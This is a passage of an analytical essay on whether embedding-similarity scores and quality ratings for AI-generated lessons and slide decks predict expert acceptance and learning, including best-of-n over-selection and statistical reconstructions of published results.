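The top-scoring lesson would therefore be acceptable about nine times in ten, compared with five in ten for a random pick. If only two of the six lessons are acceptable, the chance is about 79%, compared with 33% at random. If only one is acceptable, the chance is a little over half, compared with 17% at random, and if none are, it is zero.

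The estimate of nine in ten is reasonable if errors are spread evenly through the ranking, but too high if they concentrate at the top. A ranking can get six of nine pairs right with an unacceptable lesson in first place. If 51% of the sets had such a ranking and the rest were perfect, the average accuracy would still be 0.83. An accuracy of 0.83 alone therefore guarantees an acceptable top lesson in only 49% of sets, no better than chance. Molavi Hajiagha and colleagues could find the actual share by counting the sets in which the experts had accepted the top lesson.

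### Why a fixed cut-off is harder

In the same model, accepting or rejecting each lesson by a fixed cut-off is harder than choosing a top pick. If half of all lessons are acceptable, the best cut-off is midway between the average scores of the acceptable and unacceptable groups, and it classifies 75% of lessons correctly. This assumes that every topic has the same averages. If each topic shifts all its scores up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation as large as that within each group, the figure falls to 68%, but the top pick is still acceptable nine times in ten.

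A stricter cut-off can increase the share of passing lessons that are acceptable, but it also rejects many good ones. For 90% of the lessons that pass to be acceptable, as with the top pick, the cut-off would have to reject about two-thirds of all acceptable lessons. With the shifts between topics, this rises to about 93%.

Subtracting each topic's average from its lessons' scores would remove the shifts. But it would also hide the difference between a topic with six good lessons and one with six bad ones, and detecting that difference is a main reason to use a cut-off. A platform could instead have experts label a few lessons on each topic and set a separate cut-off for each topic, though this would take more expert time.

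Calibration helps set cut-offs but does little for ranking. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely, without changing their order. This raised the overall correlations by an average of 23% but left recovery almost unchanged. A developer who needs both a cut-off and a ranking therefore has to test each one separately.

### Changing the embedding model

Two embedding models can agree broadly about which texts are similar and still select different ones. The clearest evidence comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, where researchers now use embeddings to screen questions and statements before experts or test-takers see them. One procedure for this is AI-GENIE (Automatic Item Generation and Validation with Network-Integrated Evaluation), which works as follows:

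1. A language model writes a large number of test items, such as statements that people rate as true or false of themselves. It sees its recent items so that it repeats itself less.
2. An embedding model turns each item into an embedding.
3. A method called unique variable analysis removes items that are nearly redundant.
4. Exploratory graph analysis links items with similar embeddings into a network, then divides the network into communities of closely linked items. Each community should correspond to one thing that the test measures.
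5. The program repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data and removes items that don't stay in the same community.
6. It divides the remaining items into communities again, and these form the shortlist.

Silveira, Morais and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*, applied the procedure to existing questions instead of generated ones. They collected 284 questions that researchers had asked listeners about computer-generated music. The redundancy check cut these to 57, which fell into six communities, including rhythm, melody and lyrics. Silveira and colleagues used one embedding model and suggest comparing several in future work.

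Brooks (2026) made such a comparison in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, using 32,000 personality-test items that two language models wrote under two sets of instructions. The items covered five traits with four attributes each, such as "curious" for openness. Brooks then ran all the items through five embedding configurations, each with its own model and settings, and two methods of building the network.

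To build a test form from the surviving items, Brooks scored each item by how much closer it was to descriptions of its own attribute than to those of any competing attribute. The program then chose the two highest-scoring items for each of the 20 attributes. The resulting 40-item forms shared a median of 6 items when Brooks changed only the embedding configuration, and 29 when Brooks changed only the rule for combining the two network methods.

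Six shared items is still far more than chance would produce. Each form drew on 8,000 items, or 400 per attribute before screening, so two randomly chosen forms would usually share none. The configurations also agreed fairly well (0.73 to 0.87) on which pairs of items were more similar. But the program kept only the top of each ranking, where many items had nearly the same score. Two configurations shared, on average, only one of their four highest-ranked items for an attribute.

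The configurations could even differ on what an item measured. One item was about acknowledging that another person is more skilled. Three configurations placed it closest to "humble", as intended, but the other two placed it closest to "compassionate".

The usual checks would not reveal these differences, because every completed form had its full number of items for all 20 attributes. Each analysis began with a smaller set of 80 items, and screening sometimes removed every item for an attribute from that set. With one network method, this happened in 119 of 1,596 cases with the BGE-M3 embedding model and 27 of 1,600 with the largest Qwen model.

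Brooks didn't give the forms to experts or respondents, so the study can't show that any form was better than another. If an attribute has dozens of equally good items, two forms with few items in common could work equally well. The result shows only that the choice of embedding model largely determines which items an expert would see.

Choosing one lesson from six is much less selective than choosing two items from 400, so two embedding models should agree more often on the top lesson. They can still disagree when several lessons have similar scores. Molavi Hajiagha and colleagues don't report how often their two most accurate models ranked the same video first. A platform could run two models and send a topic to a teacher when the models choose different lessons.

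### More candidates

Generating more lessons raises the chance that one is excellent, but also the chance that one is scored too highly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-*n* selection becomes more likely to pick texts whose scores don't match their true quality as the number of candidates, *n*, grows. Over-selection occurs when this effect outweighs the benefit of having more good candidates, so that the winner's quality falls while its score keeps rising.

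A lesson could get the top similarity score by repeating the reference video's wording, examples and digressions, even if beginners needed something shorter and simpler. If one draft in 100 did this and always outscored ordinary drafts, such a draft would be the top pick in 6% of sets of six, but in 63% of sets of 100. The models in the lesson study received the intended outcomes rather than the transcript, so they had little opportunity to copy it. Copying would be more likely if a developer put the reference in the prompt or had a model rewrite each lesson until its score rose. LLM judges can have a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues found that their grader gave too many points to some proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but had false central claims.

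Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that shows why such errors matter more as *n* grows. Let *u* be a text's position among all possible texts for a request, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of texts at that position. The average quality of the winner is then

*V*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*

The weight *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ moves towards the top of the ranking as *n* increases. With six candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about 6% of the time; with 64, about half the time. Bad texts in the top 1% would therefore do little harm when a program chooses from six candidates, but could ruin the results when it chooses from 64. They would hardly affect pairwise accuracy.

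*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Wrong answers can score highest even if they score lower on average, provided that their scores vary enough. The table extends the six-lesson calculation to show this. It gives the chance that the top lesson is acceptable when, in every case, half of the lessons are acceptable and pairwise accuracy is 0.83.

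| Spread of scores | Best of 6 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same for acceptable and unacceptable lessons | 90% | 98% |
| Twice as large for unacceptable lessons | 78% | 48% |

Scoring more candidates helps when the scores of accepted and rejected lessons are equally spread. In the unequal case, where rejected lessons' scores vary more, the highest-scoring of 100 lessons is slightly worse than a random pick, although the scorer still ranks 83% of pairs correctly. Nobody has reported how the spreads compare for real lessons. Rejected lessons' scores probably vary more because the lessons fail in different ways, but omissions and digressions mostly lower scores, and bad lessons are picked too often only when some of them score unusually high.

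Gui and colleagues also worked out what happens when a score equals true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on quality. If the errors are normally distributed, the quality of the selected text never falls as *n* grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are more common, quality eventually returns to that of a random pick. When normally distributed errors do depend on quality and are largest for bad texts, as in the second row of the table, quality can drop below that of a random pick. In one simulation of this last case, quality fell at large *n* even though the scorer ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, almost the same accuracy as for the generated lessons.

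Over-selection was uncommon in tests of real scorers. The tests covered 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, using a public dataset with 32 responses to each request. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs was highest when selecting from two candidates and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three other reward models, selecting from two candidates already reduced the share, and the loss reached 8 to 17 points with 32. In the six bad cases, using some labelled requests to set a smaller maximum for *n*, the number of candidates, raised the share of correct answers on other requests by about 9 points.

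Pairwise accuracy was still a useful warning sign. It was nearly as good at predicting where a lower limit would help as Gui and colleagues' own measure, which covers only the top of the ranking. None of their tests used embedding similarity or lessons, so they can't show how many drafts it is safe to select from by similarity score. Six is probably fairly safe because extreme errors are rare in such a small set. A platform that wanted to generate 50 drafts per request should first check with experts whether the selected drafts improve.

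A scorer that ranked every pair correctly would make over-selection impossible, because the best text would always have the highest score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that such a scorer is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but not always for training a language model. The model learns from differences between the scores of texts it is likely to write, so it learns very slowly when those scores are nearly equal, even if their order is perfect. In one experiment, they compressed the differences between scores without changing their order. A language model trained on these scores improved more slowly than models trained on less accurate scores with larger differences. A cosine similarity that varies much more between topics than between lessons on one topic could therefore select lessons well and still be a poor reward for training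 a model to write them.

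## Whether higher-ranked lessons taught more

Molavi and colleagues also gave some of their generated lessons to learners, since agreement with experts doesn't guarantee better learning. People who studied a top-ranked lesson did better on a question about it than people who studied a third-ranked one. The paper doesn't report the size of this difference, but its statistics imply that it was 25 percentage points in correct answers.

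### The experiment

The learner experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers drew 12 of their 22 topics at random, six in Python and six in machine learning.
2. For each topic, they took the three brief lessons that the Voyage embedding model had ranked highest out of six. They chose brief lessons to imitate a quick introduction to core concepts.
3. They recruited 360 people without programming or IT experience through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.
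4. They randomly assigned these people to three groups of 120, which received the first-, second- or third-ranked lessons. Each of the 36 lessons had ten readers.
5. Each person studied one lesson for ten minutes, then answered one multiple-choice question on the topic's key concepts. The experts had set the study time and written the questions.

Participants who gave their details were about 30 on average, and most had a university degree. They represent adult beginners reasonably well, though they may be better than most at learning from a page of text.

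All three groups covered the same 12 topics and answered the same 12 questions, so easier questions can't explain why one group did better. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that this group knew more to begin with.

### The published result

Molavi and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses ranks instead of raw scores. The test ranks all 360 learners from 1 for the lowest score to 360 for the highest, and gives learners with equal scores the average of their ranks. If the lessons taught equally well, each group's mean rank should be close to 180.5.

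| Lesson studied | Learners | Mean rank of learners' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 120 | 203.0 |
| Ranked second | 120 | 180.5 |
| Ranked third | 120 | 158.0 |

The test statistic was 15.39 with 2 degrees of freedom (p < 0.001), so chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. The researchers then compared the groups two at a time with Dunn's test. Because making three comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, to 0.017. Only the difference between first- and third-ranked lessons met this threshold (p < 0.001). The p-value was 0.049 both for first against second and for second against third.

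The evidence for the predicted order is a little stronger than those two failures suggest. The Kruskal–Wallis test ignores the order of the groups, which the researchers had predicted. Because the two gaps in mean rank are equal, a test for a steady trend would give a p-value of about 0.0001. However, all these p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat the learners as independent even though ten people read each lesson.

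### Recovering the number of correct answers

A difference of 45 in mean rank is hard for a teacher to interpret, so the counts of correct answers below are reconstructed from the published statistics. The reconstruction assumes that the researchers scored each answer as either right or wrong.

Suppose that *C* of the 360 learners answered correctly and *W* answered wrongly. The wrong answers share ranks 1 to *W*, so each gets the average, (*W* + 1)/2. The correct answers share ranks *W* + 1 to 360, so each gets (*W* + 361)/2. The difference is always 180, whatever *W* is. If a share *p* of a group answered correctly, then

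mean rank of the group = (*W* + 1)/2 + 180*p*

A difference in mean rank is therefore 180 times the difference in the share of correct answers. The first- and third-ranked lessons differ by 45 in mean rank, so their shares differ by 45/180 = 0.25, or 30 correct answers out of 120. Each of the two smaller gaps in mean rank is 22.5, which gives a difference in share of 0.125, or 15 answers.

The overall test statistic then gives the total number of correct answers. PRIMER-e's *Kruskal-Wallis test*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives the formula. With *n*ᵢ learners in group *i*, *R*ᵢ as the sum of their ranks and *N* learners in all, the statistic is

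*H* = 12/(*N*(*N* + 1)) × Σ *R*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ − 3(*N* + 1)

The published mean ranks give *H* = 11.22, well below the reported 15.39. The difference is the correction for ties, which divides *H* by

*D* = 1 − [(*C*³ − *C*) + (*W*³ − *W*)]/(*N*³ − *N*)

The correction for ties is large because, with only two possible scores, nearly everyone is tied with someone. Correcting 11.22 to 15.39 requires a *D* of about 0.729, which fits only two totals, 210 correct answers or 150. The formula gives the same *D* if right and wrong answers are swapped, so it can't show which total is correct.

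| Lesson studied | Correct answers, if 210 in total | Correct answers, if 150 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 85 of 120 (71%) | 65 of 120 (54%) |
| Ranked second | 70 of 120 (58%) | 50 of 120 (42%) |
| Ranked third | 55 of 120 (46%) | 35 of 120 (29%) |

The pairwise results agree with this. *Nonparametric pairwise multiple comparisons in independent groups using Dunn's test* (Dinno, 2015) gives the formula for Dunn's test with ties. For neighbouring groups, dividing the rank difference of 22.5 by a standard deviation of 11.47 gives *z* = 1.96 and p = 0.0499. The study's reported 0.049 is probably this value truncated to three decimals. This checks the study's arithmetic but not the assumption about scoring, because Dunn's test depends on the ties in the same way as *H*.

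The better evidence for right-or-wrong scoring is that the published gaps in mean rank fit it exactly. Under that rule, each additional correct answer raises a group's mean rank by exactly 1.5 relative to another group's, and both gaps correspond to exactly 15 additional correct answers. Partial credit would produce such a match only by luck. Molavi and colleagues have posted the questions and responses online, but the reconstructed counts have not been checked against them.

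### How large the difference is

A lead of 25 points means one more correct answer for every four learners who get the first-ranked lesson instead of the third-ranked one, but individual results still overlap a lot. Dunn's test compares groups by how often a random member of one outscores a random member of the other, as Dinno explains. If we randomly pair readers of first-ranked lessons with readers of third-ranked ones, the first-ranked lesson's reader does better in 38% of pairs and the third-ranked lesson's reader does better in 13%. In the remaining pairs, both are right or both are wrong. These percentages are the same for both reconstructed totals.

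Guessing probably makes the difference look smaller than it was. If each question had four options and learners who didn't know the answer picked one at random, the share of correct answers would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, where *k* is the share who knew the answer. A 25-point lead in correct answers would then mean a 33-point lead in knowledge. With 210 correct answers in total, 61% of those who read first-ranked lessons would have known the answer, compared with 28% of those who read third-ranked ones. With 150 correct answers, the shares would be 39% and 6%, and the third-ranked lessons would have taught almost nothing that the questions tested.

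The equal steps of 12.5 points are partly due to chance. Even if the true steps were equal, random variation would usually make the observed ones differ by several answers. A teacher therefore shouldn't assume that learning falls by the same amount with each lower place in the ranking.

The advantage of higher-ranked lessons could also have varied widely between topics. The first-ranked lessons produced 30 more correct answers than the third-ranked ones, an average of 2.5 per topic. Those 30 could be two or three extra answers on every topic, or seven or eight on each of four topics and none on the rest. Molavi and colleagues write that higher-ranked lessons "consistently" led to better performance, but they report only pooled figures.

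### What random assignment can show

The experiment randomized only which lesson each person read. A first-ranked lesson differs from a third-ranked one in many ways besides its similarity score, and any of these could have helped its readers.

*The Confounder Trap* (2026) separates the effect of reading documents that have some feature from the effect of the feature itself. Giving people documents at random is enough to estimate the effect of the documents, but the effect of the feature is harder to estimate because changing it means changing the words, which may change other features as well. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes the same obstacle and cites a condition from Fong and Grimmer for overcoming it. The condition is that any unmeasured part of a text that affects readers must be unrelated to the measured features, and nothing about ranking lessons by similarity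 makes that likely.

A teacher screening lessons may only need to know whether the ones that rank first teach more. If they do, the teacher should use them, even if they teach more because they are longer or have better examples. But this holds only while the lessons come from similar models and prompts. If a platform rewrote lessons to raise their scores, it would be relying on similarity itself to cause learning, which the experiment didn't test.

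Adjusting statistically for everything else in the text wouldn't settle the matter. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that controlling for a detailed embedding can remove the variation in the feature under study, while controlling for a crude one leaves other differences in place. The first problem is especially severe here because the similarity score is calculated from the lesson's embedding and the reference, so it can't vary once both are fixed. Analysts would have to adjust for specific features instead, such as word count, and with 36 lessons they could adjust for only a few.

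A new experiment could change one feature of a lesson at a time. For example, researchers could add a short explanation of an omitted outcome to the third-ranked lesson on a topic, then compare the two versions. They could also add some of the presenter's favourite phrases to another copy, which might raise the score without teaching anything more. The paper on latent textual treatments warns that when a language model changes one feature of a text, it tends to disturb related ones, so someone would have to check the edited lessons for unintended changes.

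### Length

Longer lessons may score higher, and they also have more room for examples and for the answer to the question. The experiment gave them a further advantage because everyone studied for ten minutes. A 500-word lesson takes two or three minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so readers of a lesson twice as long would still have had time to finish it and reread the difficult parts. People who choose their own study time might stop before finishing the longer lesson.

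Molavi and colleagues don't report the lessons' word counts, but on some topics the third-ranked lesson is probably at least as long as the first-ranked one. If the first-ranked lesson still led by about 25 points on those topics, length would not be the main reason for its lead.

### Which model wrote the lesson

Different models wrote the first- and third-ranked lessons on each topic, so the ranking may also have sorted the lessons by model. If the better models wrote most of the first-ranked lessons, a teacher could get the same benefit by always using one of those models.

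Counting how often each model appears at each rank would show how serious this problem is. If one model's lessons ranked first on some topics and third on others, researchers could compare its readers' results across those topics, though differences in question difficulty would make the comparison less reliable. A cleaner test would rank several drafts from a single model and give the first- and third-ranked drafts to learners.

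### Whether experts had rejected the third-ranked lessons

The third-ranked lessons may have taught less because experts had rejected many of them. Experts accepted 59 of the 132 brief lessons, an average of 2.7 in a set of six, so even a perfect ranking would sometimes have put a rejected lesson third. The paper doesn't report which of the 36 lessons in the experiment the experts accepted, but the model used earlier to estimate how often the top-ranked lesson is acceptable also works for the third. The model assumes normally distributed scores and a pairwise accuracy of 0.83.

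| Acceptable lessons in the set | First-ranked lesson acceptable | Third-ranked lesson acceptable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
| 2 of 6 | 79% | 31% | 48 points |

Rejected lessons were therefore probably much more common in third place, but this can hardly explain the whole result. For the experts' verdict alone to explain it, readers of accepted lessons would have to answer correctly 52 to 89 percentage points more often than readers of rejected ones (25/0.48 to 25/0.28). Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the largest possible difference is 75 points. Many rejected lessons would also have taught the tested point adequately and failed for another reason, such as an irrelevant section, which would make the difference smaller.

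The rest of the lead could come from luck, from an unusually large number of rejected lessons in third place, or from differences among the accepted lessons. The last possibility matters most to a teacher who reads every draft anyway. If first-ranked lessons still do better when both lessons are acceptable, the score adds useful information to an accept-or-reject verdict. If they don't, the score can save the teacher some reading but can't improve on the teacher's own check. Repeating the analysis on topics where the experts accepted both lessons would help answer this, though there may be only a few such topics.

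### Comparisons the experiment left out

The three groups together averaged 12.5 points less than the group that received the first-ranked lessons, so using the top lesson beat a random pick from the top three by that much. A teacher without a scorer might pick at random from all six lessons, but no group received a lesson chosen that way. The top lesson's advantage over such a pick would be larger if the three lowest-ranked lessons taught even less than the third, which seems likely but is untested.

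Screening is also meant to catch the worst lessons, but the experiment did not include any lesson ranked fourth, fifth or sixth. It found a difference within the top half of the ranking, where lessons should be relatively similar. In one respect, this is more impressive than finding a difference between the first- and last-ranked lessons, which would have been an easier test. But the experiment does not show whether the lowest-ranked lessons are harmful, useless or only slightly worse.

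Everyone was given a lesson, and no one was tested before studying, so the results can't show how much anyone learned, even from the best lessons. Educated adults can often eliminate an implausible option, so the share who could answer correctly without studying may be above the 25% expected from random guessing. No one studied a human-written lesson or the reference video either, so the results also can't show whether the top-ranked lessons are better or worse than what a teacher would otherwise use.

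### One source for the outcomes, the references and the question

The same experts set the intended outcomes, approved the reference videos and wrote the test questions. If a lesson omits something they care about, it will therefore tend to be less similar to the reference, and its readers will tend to answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose the experts want beginners to learn about `for` loops, `while` loops and `break`, and their question asks what `break` does. If one lesson covers `break` and another leaves it out, the second scores a little lower against a video that explains it, and its readers have to guess the answer. The ranking then predicts the answers even if the two lessons explain everything else equally well.

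Coverage could account for the whole 25-point lead only if many of the third-ranked lessons left out the tested point. Suppose 80% of readers answer correctly when their lesson covers the point, and 25% when it doesn't. Coverage alone would then produce the full lead if the point appeared in five or six more of the 12 first-ranked lessons than of the 12 third-ranked ones. That is a large difference, because the questions were about key concepts, which even a weak lesson usually mentions. Coverage probably explains part of the lead, and the rest may come from better explanations or some of the other differences. Anyone with the posted questions and the lessons could check this by marking which of the 36 lessons contain the answer.

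This link is arguably what the score is for. In an ordinary course, one teacher decides what students should learn, chooses the material and sets the exam. Biggs's constructive alignment requires these to fit together. If the teacher wants `break` taught, a lesson that omits it is a worse lesson, and it is useful for the score to rank it lower. Testing students on `break` hardly seems unfair in that case. The score also had less of a built-in advantage than it might have had, because the reference was not necessarily the video from which the experts took the outcomes.

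The argument is weaker if the shared source affected the wording as well as the content. Suppose the reference video calls each pass through a loop an "iteration", and the experts use the same word in their question. A lesson that also uses it gets a higher similarity score, and its readers recognise the right option more easily. Readers of an equally good lesson that says "round" may understand loops just as well but hesitate over the question. A teacher who chose the higher-scoring lesson would then help students pass this test, but might not make them any better at writing working loops.

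A second question, written by a teacher who had seen only the list of outcomes, would help to separate shared content from shared wording. Asking learners to write a short loop would be even better, because recognising a term would not be enough to get it right. Molavi and colleagues describe their results as an initial demonstration. They acknowledge that a single multiple-choice question after a short period of study is a limited measure, and call for more varied tests and longer lessons.

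## Whether judged quality predicts learning from other generated materials

The learner experiment used short written lessons. In *SLATE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether quality ratings predict learning from generated slide decks. They measured learning gain, but most of their tests used an AI model as the learner, and only a small pilot used people.

### Slide decks on unfamiliar languages

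The material came from 90 puzzles set at linguistics olympiads, contests in which students work out a language's rules from a few examples. Wu and colleagues wanted languages that rarely appear online, so that the model couldn't answer from memory, though their examples also include Turkish and Dutch. The study had five steps:

1. Annotators trained in linguistics wrote an outline for each puzzle. It listed the rules a deck had to cover, about six on average, and what it had to leave out.
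2. Ten language models each made a deck from every outline, for 900 decks in all.
3. Three LLM judges rated the decks from 1 to 5. Content validity meant covering the rules, getting them right, staying on topic and not giving away test answers. Teaching design meant worked examples, gradual steps, useful visuals, practice and a manageable amount of material.
4. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, answered the puzzle's questions, received the slides as images, and answered the same questions again.
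5. It then answered four new questions. Two applied the rules to new words in the same pattern, and two required it to use them in a different setting.

On a sample of 29 decks, the judges' ratings correlated with those of three linguists at 0.80 for content and 0.69 for design. The table gives each system's averages.

| System | Content validity | Teaching design | Slides per deck | Gain (percentage points) |
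|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.19 | 4.42 | 13.2 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 3.33 | 3.95 | 12.3 | +5.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.77 | 3.91 | 12.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.20 | 4.24 | 12.3 | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.17 | 3.72 | 6.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.01 | 4.23 | 11.6 | +0.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4.01 | 4.13 | 11.1 | −0.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.05 | 3.60 | 8.9 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.11 | 2.02 | 3.6 | −1.7 |
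| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.60 | 2.88 | 7.3 | −2.5 |

The model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly before study, and studying the decks from four systems lowered its score. Across the ten systems, gain had a rank correlation of 0.38 with content validity (p = 0.28) and 0.72 with teaching design (p = 0.019). GPT-5.4's deck had the best content but produced the fourth-largest gain, while Qwen3.6-Max's had the second-worst content and produced the second-largest gain.

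Similarity scores mostly reflect which subjects a text covers, so they are closest to two parts of the content rating, coverage and staying on topic. If the whole content rating, accuracy included, predicts gain poorly, a score that captures only part of it will probably do no better. Wu and colleagues didn't compute similarity scores for the decks, so this is an inference.

### How firm the correlations are

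With ten systems, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.8 for content and from 0.2 to 0.9 for design. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.18. Without Qwen3.6-Max, the correlations would be much closer, at 0.64 for content and 0.80 for design. Without the two systems that scored worst on design, they would be about 0 and 0.48. Wu and colleagues call the correlations suggestive rather than conclusive.

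The shared outlines also provided every system with the same list of rules, and the judges gave all the systems high marks for coverage. Because coverage hardly varied, it can't explain much of the difference in gain, even if leaving out the rules would ruin a lesson.

The number of slides would have predicted gain better than either rating. The table below gives rank correlations across the ten systems. Wu and colleagues report the first two figures in the "Gain" column, and the rest are calculated from their published averages.

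| Measure of the decks | Gain | New questions, same pattern | New questions, different setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content validity | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Teaching design | 0.72 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| Slides per deck | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Longer decks may have helped because the model still had access to the slides while it answered the second test. Its gain therefore reflects how useful a deck was for looking things up as well as how well it taught. More slides mean more tables and examples to consult, so deck length could explain part of the apparent effect of design.

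No measure predicted scores on questions that used a different setting. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the worst gain but the best score on these questions, 16.3%. The systems' scores ranged only from 11% to 16%, and each puzzle had only two such questions, so most of the differences could be due to chance. But a developer who chose decks by gain would have no evidence that those decks also help learners use the rules elsewhere.

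The four losses are uncertain too. Gains on single puzzles ranged from +68 to −50 points. If their standard deviation was about 20 points, a system's average over 90 puzzles has a margin of error of about ±4, and none of the losses clearly differs from zero. The paper's figures by difficulty are also inconsistent with its main results. Their average, weighted by the number of puzzles, is a loss of 5.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the main results show a gain of 1.9. The figures by puzzle type are consistent with the main results.

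A lower score doesn't always mean that the model learned less. After it studied GPT-5.4's deck on Dutch spelling, its score on the original questions fell from 70% to 40%, but it correctly answered both new questions on the same pattern. The deck's examples split words into stems and endings, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the model copied this format when the test required ordinary spelling. The result also depends on the learner. Claude Opus 4.7's decks raised the scores of three vision-language models by 4 to 5 points but lowered the score of a smaller one by 1.4.

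### Damaging good decks on purpose

A smaller experiment gives better evidence about causes. Wu and colleagues took ten strong decks and damaged one feature at a time. The undamaged decks produced a gain of 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The gain fell to 1.0 when one central rule was wrong, to 1.2 when worked examples were removed and abstract rules came before the evidence for them, and to 1.8 when tables and highlighting were flattened into plain text.

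Wrong content therefore did as much harm as poor design, even though content correlated less strongly with gain across the ten systems. The correlation shows which differences among these systems were associated with gain, while the experiment shows the effect of wrong content. A similarity score would probably barely change if a single rule were wrong, which is a problem for screening.

In a fourth version, the researchers put test answers into the decks. The gain rose to 4.0, but the score on questions in a different setting fell from 7.5 to 2.5. So when a test repeats questions from the lesson, a deck that teaches less can produce a higher gain.

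### The human pilot

Thirty linguistics students at a Chinese university studied decks from three of the systems, ten students per system. Each student took three puzzles, with seven minutes of study for each. The students' average gain was 15.6 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 11.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −2.7 with Gemini-3.1-Pro. The model's corresponding gains were 5.5, 1.9 and −2.5.

The three systems ranked in the same order for both kinds of learner, which Wu and colleagues report as a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.001. But three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The gaps between the students' results are stronger evidence. Gemini's decks clearly did worse than the other two systems', although nearly every deck had only one reader.

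The decks also changed students' scores and the model's scores in the same direction in 72 of 84 cases. Some of this agreement would arise anyway, because decks from the two Claude systems usually raised both.

The pilot cannot answer the main question, whether design predicts learning better than content does, because both ratings put Claude Opus 4.7 first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 second and Gemini-3.1-Pro last. Either rating would have predicted the students' results. To compare the two as predictors, researchers would have to test people on decks where the ratings disagree, such as those from Qwen3.6-Max and GLM-5.1.

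### How this fits with the learner experiment

In the learner experiment, the lessons that ranked first by similarity led those that ranked third by 25 points. That result and the weak correlation for content can both be right if coverage matters mainly when lessons omit something the test asks about. Let *c* be the share of tested points that a lesson covers, *d* the chance that a reader answers correctly on a covered point, and *g* the chance on an omitted one. Then

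share of correct answers = *g* + *c*(*d* − *g*)

Suppose *g* is 25% and *d* is 75%. If lessons cover between half and all of the tested points, scores range from 50% to 75%, and a measure of coverage predicts them well. If every lesson covers at least 90%, differences in coverage change scores by at most 5 percentage points. Design can still make a large difference, since at 95% coverage, raising *d* from 50% to 75% raises the score from 49% to 73%.

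The lessons that Molavi Hajiagha and colleagues tested probably resemble the first case, since experts had rejected many of the brief lessons and each reader gave only one answer, which a single omission could decide. The slide decks are closer to the second case. If newer models omit less, similarity scores will probably become less useful for choosing between their lessons, and teaching design will matter more.

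Wu and colleagues also compared systems' averages over 90 puzzles, which can hide how well a rating predicts the best deck for a single puzzle. They have ten decks for every puzzle, so they could calculate the correlations within puzzles from their existing data.

### Expert approval and students' results

Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Context*, tested students on material that experts had already ranked. Their system adapts university course texts to each student's subject and interests, for example by explaining neural networks through piano practice. Five experts ranked five versions of each text, including the human-written original. The adapted texts scored 82.4 on average and the originals 45.5. The researchers then randomly assigned 40 students to study either the adapted or the original version for 45 minutes. Students who studied the adapted version did better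 on a test.

The experts' preference agrees with the students' results, but only for one pair of versions, and two unrelated judgements would agree half the time. The students took no test before studying, and none of them read the other three versions that the experts ranked. The study fits the idea that presentation matters once coverage is adequate, because the system changed examples and analogies but was told to keep the core concepts. Selecting the version most similar to the original text would have led to the wrong choice, because the original would score exactly 1 against itself and every adapted version would score lower.

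*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured both expert preferences and learning gains. It tested 2,383 people before and after an hour of preparation for the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate study. Some had one of 13 AI tutors, some had a human tutor, and some watched unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 points more than the videos did, and its average effect was equivalent to that of human tutoring. Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems.

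The experts clearly preferred some AI tutors, especially Anthropic's models. But among the strongest quarter of students in the mathematics section, students using Gemini tutors had four of the five largest average gains. Northcutt and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and it covers only some of the students, so it is weak evidence that the experts' preferences failed to predict learning. The experts did seem to detect errors, since students disputed fewer answers in mathematics practice problems from the tutors whose problems the experts preferred (rank correlation 0.71). The researchers have released their data, so others can compare expert preference with learning gain across all the tutors.

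### Tutors who check every message

Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi report a classroom trial of human screening in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, an AI tutor. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it. Pupils outside the tutoring group got a prewritten hint instead.

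| Support | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

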